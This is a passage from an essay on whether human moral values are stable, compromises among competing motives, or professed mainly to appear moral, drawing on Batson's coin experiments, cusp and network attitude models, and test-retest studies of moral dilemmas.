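Ainslie divides a person by time, into the Ruth of Sunday and the Ruth of Friday. It is also possible to divide her by motive. Jan Kulveit's *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay about what it means to do what someone wants, models a person as having three components:

- a set of parts with different goals or preferences, which may or may not resemble agents
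- a model of the world that all the parts share
- an aggregation mechanism, which turns what the parts favour into action

The psychologist Robert Kurzban similarly describes the mind as a collection of specialised systems. Kulveit's version is only a toy model, but it helps distinguish several ways Ruth's conduct could change.

Suppose her concern for animals counts 5 towards refusing the chicken, and her appetite and her wish to please the host each count 2 against. The total is 1, so she refuses. If her grandmother cooked the meal, pleasing the host may count 4 against. The total is then minus 1, and she eats the chicken, though she cares about animals just as much as before. If she learns that the chicken came from a humane farm, her model of the world changes, and she may eat it even though her motives haven't changed. If she combined her motives differently, so that any sufficiently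 strong moral objection acted as a veto, she would refuse factory-farmed chicken even at her grandmother's.

The model also shows why "what Ruth wants" is ambiguous. It could mean what she decides overall, what each of her parts favours, or what she would decide if she combined her motives so that none could be better satisfied without sacrificing another. Kulveit gives the example of someone who asks for help choosing a holiday with her partner, although years of thought would show her that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone. A helper who went by her decision would find somewhere nice, but one who went by the motives she would side with after that thought might book somewhere horrible to make them break up.

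This is a difficulty for anyone looking for Ruth's true values, including defenders of the stable-values view. But her values could still be stable under this model. If her parts and her way of combining them stayed the same for decades, she would act predictably in any given situation, and it would be natural to say she has lasting values. The compromise view therefore needs the further claim that the parts, their strengths or the way they combine often change.

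Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in a 2022 essay, offers one reason why competing influences might change in strength from one setting to the next. They suggest that people acquire motives through reinforcement. When a thought or an action leads to something rewarding, a person becomes more likely to repeat it in similar circumstances. Over time she acquires many separate motives, or "shards", each with the most influence in situations like those where she learned it. For example, a toddler who has enjoyed juice wants it most when juice is in sight.

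Ruth may have come to care about animals while watching documentaries and talking to friends who shared her concern, and come to like roast chicken at family meals. If so, she will feel the concern most strongly in conversation and the appetite most strongly at the table. She may be sincere in both settings and not notice the difference, because she is rarely in both at once.

On Schwartz's account, Ruth has one ranking of values and the situation affects only which of them she applies, whereas on the shard account the ranking itself may differ between the documentary and the dinner. These possibilities are hard to tell apart by watching her, but it would help to ask her at the table how much animals matter to her compared with other things, and see whether her answer is the same as it was after the documentary. The shard account is mainly an argument from how reinforcement works, so for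 now it is best treated as a plausible guess about human values.

### Whether values change or only unfold

The compromise view also implies that people's values can change. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that they do, and distinguishes three kinds of change. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one, as when someone comes to think that animals matter morally and gives up meat. In development, a person acquires a new value and keeps the others, as when someone who values courage comes to value compassion too. In refinement, a person keeps a value but understands it differently. For example, someone who thinks honesty means not saying false things may later decide that it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

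Ammann's main argument is that people have limited minds and keep encountering things they have never thought about. They cannot already have a view on all of these things, so forming one must add to or alter their values. She also points to transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which can change what people care about in ways they could not have foreseen.

Ammann argues that a person's later values were latent all along only if they could not have turned out differently. She imagines a child who thinks all violence is atrocious. He could grow up to be a pacifist, or he could decide that a state needs a monopoly on force to keep violence down. His early feeling is compatible with both views, and insisting that one of them was already latent in him would not help anybody predict which.

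This argument is convincing, but it shows only that a value could have turned out differently, not that it is unstable now. A woman who grew up in Leeds would have spoken Finnish if she had grown up in Helsinki, but she is in no danger of forgetting her English. Defenders of the stable-values view can accept almost everything Ammann says about children and add that adults' values are mostly fixed. Refinement is hardly evidence against their view, since a person who worries about statements that are true but misleading is taking honesty more seriously than before.

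Another reply is that only shallow values change, in the service of deeper ones that don't. If someone wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolates, and loses interest when she learns that it is empty, she still likes chocolate. Ammann does not dispute the reply if it means only that some values change less easily than others. It would threaten her argument if every change were like the yellow box, so that a man who comes to love poetry, for example, has just found a new way to get pleasure. Even then, it would not show that moral values are fixed, because if pleasure is the only fixed value, honesty and fairness are among the shallow ones.

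### Values as resting points

Bargains explain how people can keep a value despite temptation, but people also keep many values without any sign of inner struggle. Some psychologists explain this stability by studying how the elements of an attitude support one another.

In 2016, Jonas Dalege, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that an attitude is a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviour that influence one another. For example, Ruth might believe that chickens suffer, feel sick at footage of slaughterhouses, tell her friends that factory farming is wrong and usually buy tofu, with each of these making the others more likely. If she starts to doubt that chickens suffer, her disgust and her habits will tend to restore the belief. The mathematics comes from a physics model of how the atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbours. When the links are strong, the network tends to settle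 into one of two consistent states, for or against, and stay there. When they are weak, one element can change without affecting the others much.

Dalege and colleagues later studied American voters' attitudes to presidential candidates between 1980 and 2012. In elections where the elements of these attitudes were more tightly connected, the attitudes predicted votes better. This supports the idea that connections make an attitude strong. But the study compared whole electorates, so it does not show that any individual's attitude has two resting states.

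The simplest model with two resting states is the cusp model, which van der Maas, Rob Kolstein and Joop van der Pligt applied to attitudes in 2003. It can be worked through with invented numbers. Let x be the strength of Ruth's commitment to avoiding factory-farmed meat. Near +1 she keeps the commitment, and near −1 she has abandoned it. Let h be the pressure on her, which is negative when it pushes her towards eating the meat. Her commitment settles where

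x³ − x = h

With no pressure, this equation has three solutions: +1, 0 and −1. The outer two are attractors, states the system returns to after a small push but not after a large enough one. The middle one is a tipping point between them. If a bad week lowers Ruth's commitment from +1 to 0.4, it climbs back to +1, but if it falls below 0, it continues down to −1.

| Pressure (h) | Commitment kept | Tipping point | Commitment abandoned |
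|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | −1.13 |
| −0.4 | none | none | −1.16 |

Suppose Ruth moves in with friends who eat meat every day, and the pressure slowly builds. Her commitment is 0.95 when the pressure is −0.1, 0.88 at −0.2 and 0.79 at −0.3, so her value would still look firm to anyone watching. At about −0.385, the upper resting point meets the tipping point and both disappear. With slightly more pressure, her commitment falls to about −1.16.

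If she then moves out and the pressure returns to zero, her commitment does not recover. It settles at −1, because that is now the nearest resting point. Restoring it would require a pressure of more than 0.385 in the opposite direction. Under this equation, a value can resist small pressures for years, then collapse under a slightly larger one and not recover when that pressure ends.

At a pressure of −0.3, Ruth's commitment has weakened by only about a fifth, but its distance from the tipping point has fallen by more than half, from 1 to 0.45. A single bad evening that she would have got over before she moved in could now change her for good.

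In the full model, the equation is x³ − ax = h, where a is how involved the person is in the issue. If a is zero or less, there is only one resting point, and her commitment rises and falls gradually with the pressure. At a = 2, it takes a pressure of 1.09 to flip her commitment, almost three times as much as at a = 1. The model therefore implies that people who care a great deal about an issue will resist longer than others and, if they do change, will change suddenly.

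This seems true of some people who lose their religion or leave a political party. But people often keep their doubts to themselves for years, so a sudden announcement does not always mean a sudden change. Two clusters of opinion are also easy to find in a survey, but they show only that people disagree with one another. To test the model properly, researchers would have to follow the same people while the pressure on them rose and then fell.

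### Incoherent values and later change

If values are compromises, those that fit together badly should change first. The best evidence on this comes from *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, in which Ella Daniel, Anat Bardi and colleagues combined 13 samples of children and adolescents from six countries. The 7,126 participants had reported their values between two and six times.

The researchers first measured how well each child's values fitted a circle like Schwartz's. A child fits badly if she cares a lot about achievement but very little about power, its neighbour on the circle, or if she cares equally about obeying rules and thinking for herself. They then measured how much the child's values had changed by later surveys. Using different measures of fit and change, they calculated 88 correlations, of which 80 were positive and statistically significant. Of the other eight, six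 were positive and two were negative, but none was significant.

The average correlations between how incoherent children's values were and how much those values changed ranged from 0.15 to 0.20 when the researchers measured incoherence against Schwartz's theoretical circle, and from 0.29 to 0.40 when they measured it against the usual pattern in the child's own sample. Incoherence therefore accounts for about 2 to 16 per cent of the differences in how much children's values changed. Age made little difference to the link.

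We would expect this on both versions of the compromise view. Like the employee torn between conformity and self-direction, a child who cares equally about obedience and independence has only an unstable compromise between them. In the network model, values that do not support each other are easier to change.

But the finding falls well short of proving the view. The researchers say their results do not reveal a mechanism, though they suggest several possible ones. Children might dislike feeling inconsistent, or they might have trouble acting on values that conflict. They might also be absorbing the values of the people around them, which would fit the stronger correlations for the pattern in each child's own sample. Careless answers could also explain the finding, because a child who answers carelessly will seem to have incoherent values the first time and different values the second time,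 even if her real values are coherent and have not changed.

The researchers also did not preregister the study, and because some children dropped out or skipped questions, the main correlations cover only 63 to 74 per cent of the relevant participants. They chose to study young people because adults' values change much less. They suggest that children may explore different values until they reach a coherent and stable system. If so, the compromise view may describe how people acquire their values better than it describes the values they end up with.

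### Who strikes the compromise

A compromise normally requires someone to make it. If Ruth decides between her competing motives, she must have some standard for deciding, and that standard looks like a stable value. If nobody decides, it is hard to see why the result should count as her values rather than as something that happens to her.

Ainslie's account is partly an attempt to explain the will without a decider. In *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie (2005) contrasts his view with conventional theories, in which a governing faculty such as the ego weighs up future choices consistently. He thinks bargains can hold with nobody in charge. For decades, countries have avoided using nuclear weapons, although no world government stops them, because each expects that using one would make nuclear war more widespread. Ainslie says a person can similarly have "a will without an organ". The cusp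 model needs a decider even less, because a ball stays in its hollow without any decision.

This shows that a settlement can exist without anyone to arrange it. It is less clear that bargaining describes how people make up their minds. When Ruth thinks about whether chickens suffer, she seems to be asking what is true and what she ought to do about it, and she would be surprised to hear that she was negotiating. Ainslie acknowledges in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012) that his hypothesis has taken him "beyond both documented fact and common sense", and that we experience ourselves as basically unitary.

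That experience is not decisive, because people are often wrong about why they do things. But defenders of the compromise view probably need to treat Ruth's judgment about what is right as a special influence that can change how much weight her other motives get. This brings them partway back to Frankfurt's view that people's own values are the ones they endorse. The two views still differ on whether that endorsement lasts or can itself be renegotiated.

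### What the view rules out

The compromise view can seem even harder to refute than its rival. If Ruth refuses the chicken, her concern for animals was the stronger motive, and if she eats it, her appetite was. Inferring the strength of her motives from what she did can explain any choice after she makes it, but can't predict what she will choose. Explanations that use parts or shards have the same problem, because someone can always invent another part or shard to fit what she did.

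Ainslie accepts a version of this charge. His model cannot predict one definite choice from what someone stands to gain, because her choice also depends on what she expects of herself, and that expectation depends on what she chooses. Ruth has a good reason to keep her rule if she is confident that it will hold, but not otherwise. Two people with the same motives could therefore behave quite differently.

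However, the models do rule some things out. Ainslie's would be wrong if people were as likely to switch from the chicken to the clear conscience as dinner approached as the other way, or if deciding several choices at once didn't make them more patient. The cusp model would be wrong about moral values if strongly committed people changed gradually, or went back to their old values as soon as the pressure on them stopped. Anyone who wants to explain Ruth's behaviour by the strength of her motives can also measure them beforehand, for example by asking her on Sunday and again on Friday morning. The objection does apply to people who use the view only to explain behaviour after the event.

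The compromise view predicts that people's answers to moral questions will stay similar until the influences on them change. If Ruth takes a job on a poultry farm or falls in love with a vegan, her answers should change. They should also depend on where someone asks her. Defenders of stable values can explain some change of this kind, but they would not expect much of it when Ruth has learned nothing new.

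The compromise view and the stable-values view both predict that temptation will have more power when it is close. The compromise view also predicts that people will act against their values more often when they have a good excuse to treat the occasion as an exception, and less often when they see it as a test of what they will do in future.

The view predicts that after people break a value, the old balance will return if the lapse was small or they can attribute it to special circumstances. If the lapse was serious enough to destroy their confidence in the value, or to push them past a tipping point, it predicts that they will go on breaking the value even after the temptation has gone. The stable-values view predicts that most people will still hold the value in either case.

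On this view, reflection is one more influence on a person's values. It may make them more coherent, but there could be more than one coherent set of values she could reach, and which one she reaches may depend on where she starts and what she happens to think about first. If people who start with very different values and reflect separately usually end up with the same ones, that would be evidence against the view, unless they had been under much the same influences all along.

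## The view that professed values serve mainly to appear moral

If the appearance view is right, Ruth may sincerely believe what she says when she condemns factory farming, but she keeps saying it because it makes her look good to her friends or to herself.

The social psychologist Daniel Batson designed the best-known experiments on this question. He distinguished moral integrity, which is wanting to be moral, from moral hypocrisy, which is wanting to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices of being moral if possible. He used "hypocrisy" to mean a motive rather than a kind of conduct. Both motives usually lead people to behave well, so to tell them apart he needed a situation in which people could look fair without being fair.

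### Batson's coin

In the first study of *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997), each participant decided alone which of two tasks she would do and which a stranger would do. One task earned raffle tickets for a 30-dollar prize, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The researchers told participants that they would never meet the stranger, who would not know that anyone had made a choice. In fact there was no stranger. Sixteen of the 20 participants gave themselves the better task. On a scale from 1 to 9 for how morally right their choice was, they rated it 4.4 on average, while those who gave the better task away averaged 8.4.

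Another 20 participants faced the same choice, but also got a coin and a statement that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance. They could choose whether to flip the coin. Ten did, and nine of them took the better task. A fair coin would give at least nine of ten flippers the better task only about 1 per cent of the time, so some of them almost certainly ignored the result. The participants who didn't flip the coin took the better task just as often. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reports that participants who took the better task after flipping the coin rated their choice at 7.11, while those who took it without flipping rated theirs at 3.56.

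We can estimate how many flippers were ready to cheat. Suppose a share w of them would take the better task whatever the coin showed, and the rest would obey it. Then the share who end up with the better task is

w + (1 − w)/2

This comes to 90 per cent when w is 80 per cent. Only about half of these people would have needed to cheat, because the coin would have favoured the rest anyway.

Only ten people flipped the coin in Batson's experiment, but later researchers have used much larger samples. Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiment with Batson's materials. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran three online versions, in which people decided who would do a 5-minute arithmetic task and who would do a 20-minute one.

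| Study | Participants | Chose to let chance decide | Of these, took the better task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batson and colleagues, with coin | 20 | 50% | 90% |
| Defever | 161 | 50% | 70% |
| Dong and colleagues, own coin | 218 | 46% | 68% |
| Dong and colleagues, computerised randomiser | 326 | 72% | 88% |
| Dong and colleagues, own coin | 607 | 40% | 69% |

In the later studies with real coins, about 70 per cent of flippers took the better task, which makes w about 40 per cent. That is half of Batson's figure and probably more accurate. Defever also filmed the participants, and 16 of them, a tenth of the whole sample, lost the flip and took the better task anyway. Another 63 took the better task without flipping.

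### Other explanations of the result

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, used a coin labelled "self" on one side and "other" on the other, and the result was no fairer. This ruled out the possibility that the people who flipped the coin had been confused and decided only afterwards what heads meant.

Two further explanations were that participants didn't have the standard of fairness clearly in mind, and that the flippers' high ratings came from people who had won honestly. Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, found no support for either. To test the second, they secretly watched participants. Those who cheated rated their choice at 5.56, still above the 3.89 of those who took the better task without flipping. In Defever's results, honest winners rated their choice at 7.71, those who lost the flip but took the better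 task anyway at 5.06, and those who took it without flipping at 4.32, but only the winners clearly differed from the rest. Cheats may feel a little better than people who are openly selfish, but honest winners probably account for much of the original gap between 7.11 and 3.56.

Batson thought that flippers kept a good opinion of themselves by not comparing their behaviour with the moral standard. He therefore put some participants in front of a mirror, which earlier researchers had used to increase self-awareness. Exactly half of these flippers took the better task, as expected from a fair coin. This result is famous, but there were only ten flippers. When Defever tried mirrors, 68 per cent of flippers took the better task with no mirror, 73 per cent with one mirror and 70 per cent when surrounded by mirrors. The mirror result is therefore probably weak evidence for Batson's explanation.

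In another version, participants sat in front of the mirror but nobody mentioned fairness before they chose. They behaved less morally, and some said afterwards that taking the better task was the moral choice. Batson and colleagues concluded that people who cannot avoid comparing their behavior with their moral standard will adjust the standard if nobody has specified it beforehand.

The best evidence for the appearance view may come from a simpler change to the experiment, which led participants to expect that the stranger would learn how the tasks had been assigned. Sie reports that 80 per cent of them used the coin, but that they did not divide the tasks any more fairly.

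### Whether the cheats fool themselves

Some of these people may have meant to be fair until they saw what they could lose by it. In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001), Batson and Elizabeth Thompson call this "overpowered integrity". They let participants ask the experimenter to flip the coin, which made cheating impossible. Of those who wanted to use a coin, 80 per cent chose this option. When poor performance on the dull task would bring electric shocks, only 25 per cent did, and half of the participants just took the better task. This looks more like weakness of will than a wish to appear moral.

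*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* points to the opposite conclusion. In its three studies, 256 people played a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. Participants were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result, which suggests they knew what they were doing. The two findings are hard to reconcile. Money may make people more calculating than raffle tickets do, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

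Dong and colleagues found that people led to feel morally superior were less likely to take the shorter task outright, but no less likely to cheat after choosing to let chance decide. If feeling superior had made people care more about fairness, they should have cheated less too. But in the first of the three studies, the effect appeared only in combination with how much people identified with being moral, and it was barely significant.

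### Moral wiggle room

People can also avoid finding out whether they are being unfair. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had participants choose either 6 dollars for themselves and 1 dollar for a stranger, or 5 dollars each. About 74 per cent chose the equal split, so most were willing to give up a dollar to be fair.

In a second version, participants could see that A paid them 6 dollars and B paid them 5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out at no cost, but about 44 per cent did not. When the stranger's payments were the same as in the first version, only about 38 per cent of participants chose B.

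If participants in the first version had chosen B because they cared what the stranger got, most people in the second version should have clicked. Many didn't, seemingly because they wanted to avoid being someone who knowingly leaves a stranger with 1 dollar. Ruth does the same when she doesn't read the label on the chicken.

The original experiment was small, but the effect has held up. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40 per cent avoided learning how their choice would affect others, and people were 15.6 percentage points less likely to be generous when they could avoid this information than when they were told outright. The effect is large, but most people still chose to look. Those who did were 7 points more likely to be generous than those who were told outright, presumably because people who care about others are more likely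 to look. The results suggest that some people are fair because they care about others, and some are fair only when they have no excuse not to be.

### Evolutionary explanations

Kurzban argues in *Hypocrisy* that we should expect people to be inconsistent if the mind is a collection of specialised systems. An organism with a single system for both speech and action would do as it said, but natural selection has given people many systems, some of which work against each other. If one system helps Ruth to condemn what her friends condemn and another helps her to get enough to eat, the two may conflict. In his book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, Kurzban compares the part of the mind responsible for speech to a press secretary, who can defend a government more convincingly if he doesn't know everything it does.

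The biologist Robert Trivers made a related argument in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Deceiving others is often useful, so natural selection favours those who can detect deception. This favours deceivers who do not know they are deceiving, because they show fewer signs of it. Trivers and William von Hippel later added that self-deceivers don't have to keep two versions of events in mind, and that people who discover the deception punish them less.

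Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), with 688 participants. After a difficult test, they told half of the participants that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. These participants became more overconfident than the rest, even in their private reports. The researchers also artificially raised some people's confidence, which made them more persuasive. The experiment supports Trivers's mechanism, but for beliefs about ability rather than moral values.

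Neither argument establishes the appearance view. Kurzban argues that people have competing systems, but not that the one that talks about morality exists to impress others, so his argument is equally consistent with the compromise view. Trivers's argument is about why a tendency evolved, not what motivates people now. Parents' love for their children presumably evolved because it spread the parents' genes, but very few parents are thinking about their genes when they care for their children. Similarly, people may care about fairness for its own sake, even if they evolved to do so because fair people had better reputations.

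### Excusing one's own group

In 2007, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported that hypocrisy extends to groups. Their participants thought it fairer to take an easy task and leave a harder one for another person when they had done so themselves than when a stranger had. They were similarly lenient towards strangers in their own group, although the experimenters had formed the groups on a trivial basis and marked them with coloured wristbands.

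Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the study online with 610 Americans, then ran a version with 606 Democrats and Republicans. They did not replicate the original findings, but they did find some bias. People favoured their own group in the first experiment, where the groups were trivial, and were harsh on the other party in the second. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the study.

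This undermines the claim that people excuse members of their own group the way they excuse themselves, at least when the group means nothing to them. It leaves open whether they do so for a group they care about. It has little bearing on the coin experiments or moral wiggle room, which are about what people do when they have something to gain.

### Replies to the view

About half of the participants in most of these studies did not flip the coin, which is the most obvious difficulty for this view. Flipping it took almost no effort, and they could have ignored the result, so someone who mainly wanted to look moral would have flipped. Most of those who didn't flip took the better task, and in Batson's study they gave themselves a low mark for it, so they were selfish without pretending otherwise.

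Others were fair in private. Seventeen of Defever's participants gave the better task away without flipping, and at least some flippers who lost accepted the result. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ensured stricter privacy in a 1994 dictator game, where not even the experimenters could tell who had given what. About two thirds of the players gave nothing, far more than in ordinary dictator games. So being observed matters a great deal, but about a third still gave money away when no one could know who they were.

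Defenders of the appearance view can reply that these people were trying to look good to themselves. The philosopher Joshua May thinks this reply concedes too much. In *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue* (2017), he asks why participants who believed nobody would find out bothered to fiddle with the coin at all. In his view, they needed to be able to justify what they did, and this need makes sense only in someone who already cares about being moral. The same goes for guilt, since a person who wanted only to avoid blame would feel fear instead. May doesn't claim that the participants were virtuous, and he thinks self-interest probably moved them as well.

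This argument is convincing against the claim that people do not care about morality. It is a less convincing defence of their integrity, because a person can want to think of herself as fair without much wanting others to be treated fairly. The two desires lead to different behaviour when she can easily keep her good opinion of herself, by flipping a coin and ignoring the result or by not clicking a button. But if every private act of fairness counts as showing off to oneself, no behaviour could count against the appearance view. The view is more informative when it predicts that people will take such easy options whenever they can.

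Sie doubts that taking the better task was wrong. Suppose two people kneel to pick up a stranger's spilled groceries and both see an expensive bracelet at the same moment. Tossing a coin for it seems fair. But if one of them arrives a little later, the other does not owe her a coin toss. Batson's participants had been lucky enough to get the choice, and the other person was nowhere in sight, so they were more like the person who got there first. Sie argues that they accepted the equal-chance rule only because the experimenters presented it as the moral one. On her reading, the experiments show that people are very sensitive to anything labelled "moral".

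Defever asked participants which way of assigning the tasks was most moral, and 72 per cent said flipping a coin, using some other fair method or giving the other person the better task. Only two people in the whole sample said taking it for oneself. Sie could answer that people asked what is "most moral" may describe an ideal rather than a duty. That is a good defence of those who never flipped the coin, but a weak one of the 16 who flipped, lost and took the better task anyway, because they had chosen a fair procedure and then ignored its result.

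Finally, people benefit from looking fair only if others value fairness, so the appearance view cannot be true of a society in which nobody has moral standards. It could still be true of a society whose members hold one another to moral standards but follow those standards mainly to avoid blame. Ruth, for example, can want her friends to be honest with her, and think badly of them when they are not, whether or not she is honest herself.

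### The uses of hypocrisy

Professing values may do good even when people do it mostly for show. Hallsworth argues in *Our Obsession with Hypocrisy Is Making Things Worse* that societies work better when they tolerate some hypocrisy, because it allows useful compromises and lets people aim at standards they don't yet meet. The political theorist Jon Elster described one way that professing values could do good. People who argue in public usually have to appeal to the common good, whatever their motives, and are then under pressure to act consistently with what they said. If Ruth's friends remember her speech about chickens, for example, she may find it harder to eat one.

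Hallsworth also quotes Freud, who wrote in 1915 that anyone who follows rules that go against his instincts "may objectively be described as a hypocrite". This definition is too broad. A man who resists the urge to hit someone who has insulted him is exercising self-control. He would be a hypocrite only if he claimed never to feel such urges, or blamed other people for feeling them.

Hallsworth worries that people who hunt for hypocrisy become hypocrites themselves. During the Covid-19 pandemic, eight in ten people in Britain said they followed the rules all or nearly all of the time, but only one in ten thought others did. He does not defend every kind of hypocrisy, and he singles out double standards as especially harmful, as when politicians ignore restrictions they impose on everyone else. This seems right, because Ruth's speech can do some good even if she breaks her own rule, but much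 less if her friends conclude that she thinks the rule applies only to other people.

### Predictions

The appearance view treats breaking a value partly as a gamble. Defever sets it out as a comparison between what a person gains if nobody catches her and what she loses if somebody does. If b is the benefit, c the cost of being caught and p the chance of it, she should break the value when

b(1 − p) > cp

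If eating the chicken is worth 10 to Ruth and her friends' disapproval is worth minus 40, she should eat it whenever the chance that they find out is below 20 per cent. Defever meant his mirrors as a cue that someone was watching, but they did not make the students behave better. However, mirrors are a poor substitute for witnesses, and the students had little to fear from anyone.

On this view, Ruth's answers to moral questions should depend on who is asking. They could stay the same for decades if she keeps the same friends, and change quickly if she starts spending time with people who admire different things. Her answers to an anonymous survey should also differ from those she gives a friend, and by more than we would expect on the other two views.

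The view also predicts that people will break their values mostly in private, or where the facts are vague enough to allow a flattering account of what they did. On this view, they will prefer not to know facts that would rule out that account. If nobody sees them break a value, they will keep professing it and blaming others who break it, and will feel guilty mainly when they think they might be found out.

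If people profess values mainly to appear moral, reflection should make them better at defending those values without doing much to change how they act in private. If Ruth spent an afternoon alone thinking about chickens, changed her mind in a way her friends would dislike, and told them so, her behavior would be hard to explain on this view. It is already hard to explain why some people hid Jews during the Second World War and told nobody for years.

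## Whether people give the same moral answers over time

The simplest way to test whether people's moral answers last is to ask them the same question twice. All three views predict that Ruth will give the same answer if she has learned nothing new and has the same influences and audience. Researchers have repeated moral dilemmas after days or weeks, and questionnaires about general values after years.

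### The same dilemma a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by causing one death. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names for the second round to make the stories harder to recognise.

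Almost half of the ratings (49 per cent) had changed. About half of those changes were only of degree, but 14 per cent of all ratings crossed from "should" to "should not" or back. The average crossing covered 3.56 points, more than half the width of the scale, so most of these people were not just shifting slightly around the midpoint. The crossings were also spread across many participants. More than half crossed over on at least one dilemma, but only about 5 per cent did so on three or more.

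The correlation between first and second ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings lined up perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Helzer and colleagues had earlier found the same figure with yes-or-no answers, and concluded that people's judgments were highly consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong are less comfortable, because psychologists sometimes use a single dilemma to decide whether someone is a utilitarian, and about one person in seven would get a different result a week later. Both readings seem fair, since the correlation is high enough to show that people differ in lasting ways but too low to predict reliably what any one person will say a week later.

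### Whether people had reasons for changing

The stable-values view allows people to change their minds for good reasons. To find out whether participants had done so, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third round, in which 241 people gave usable answers, and looked for signs of reasoning in three ways.

People who had switched sides between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again before the third, whereas people who change their minds for a reason should mostly keep their new answer. The researchers conclude that the changes did not generally last, but that probably goes too far. If 9 per cent of the people who had not switched before did so in the third round, five times the odds would mean that about 33 per cent of the earlier switchers switched again, so two thirds of the earlier changes would have lasted. The result still shows that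 some answers are much less settled than others.

If people changed their answers for reasons, open-minded and reflective people should also have changed more. The researchers measured how willing participants were to revise their beliefs, how much they enjoyed thinking, and how well they did on maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers. None of these predicted whether people's ratings changed. However, people who enjoyed thinking were slightly more likely to cross the midpoint, and people who did well on the puzzles were slightly less likely to. This is a fairly weak test, since the questions about enjoying thinking were unreliable in this sample, and reflective people may change less because they thought harder the first time.

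When the researchers asked, nearly half of the participants said they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas between rounds, but only 16 per cent said they had changed their mind as a result. These people accounted for about 19 per cent of the crossings. People often misjudge why they changed their minds, and some who reported a change had not altered any rating.

Together, these results make it unlikely that reasons explain most of the changes, though they may explain some. A better test would give people arguments between rounds and see which changes followed. People may also have been reacting to things that should not matter, such as tiredness or mood. In *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), the same two researchers tested whether the same participants gave different verdicts when a case was presented differently. They concluded that there was now stronger evidence that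 some moral judgments are unreliable.

### Clear cases and close calls

Dilemmas about killing one person to save five are hard by design. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, compared hard cases with easy ones by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In their second study, participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. These are two of them:

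| | Clear pair: A | Clear pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Normal | Overweight |
| Share of choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% |

For each pair of patients, the researchers measured stability as the percentage of times a participant chose the patient she chose more often. It averaged between 99.0 and 99.6 per cent for the three clear pairs, and between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent for the three hard ones. Someone who tossed a coin twenty times would score about 59 per cent, so the figures for the hard pairs are less impressive than they may seem. Only five of the 52 participants chose the same way every time on all six pairs.

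The sample was small, and the researchers excluded 30 of their 82 recruits for answering too few questions. A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the considerations conflicted. Over 1,400 people had started that study, so those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

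Carelessness does not seem to be the explanation. In Boerstler's study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice on a hard pair, in one case 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. Nor was the number of differences between the patients to blame, because the clear pair in the table differs in every respect. What mattered was how close the call was for that participant. The researchers estimated this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of analysing choices between pairs:

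ln(P(A) / P(B)) = S(A) − S(B)

P is the probability of choosing a patient, and S is the patient's priority score, which adds up the patient's features, weighted by how much each matters to the participant. If patient A's score is 4.6 higher than the other patient's, the participant will choose A 99 per cent of the time. If it is 1.8 higher, she will choose A 86 per cent of the time. Someone whose weights never change, and whose choices always involve the same amount of chance, could therefore produce both results.

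This fits the stable-values view quite well. Ruth's values may settle the clear cases and leave the close ones open, and if she thinks two patients have equal claims, she can choose differently on different days without being inconsistent. But this means that stable values settle less than most people would hope. People most need guidance when their values conflict, as Ruth's do over a dinner cooked by her grandmother.

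The compromise view predicts the contrast more directly, because a small influence can change the answer only when the competing influences are nearly balanced. On this view, the weights themselves also shift, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4 per cent for models of two different people. But simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only 88.6 per cent, so more than half of the apparent inconsistency comes from fitting models to limited data. The rest might come from shifting weights, or from an element of chance in each choice.

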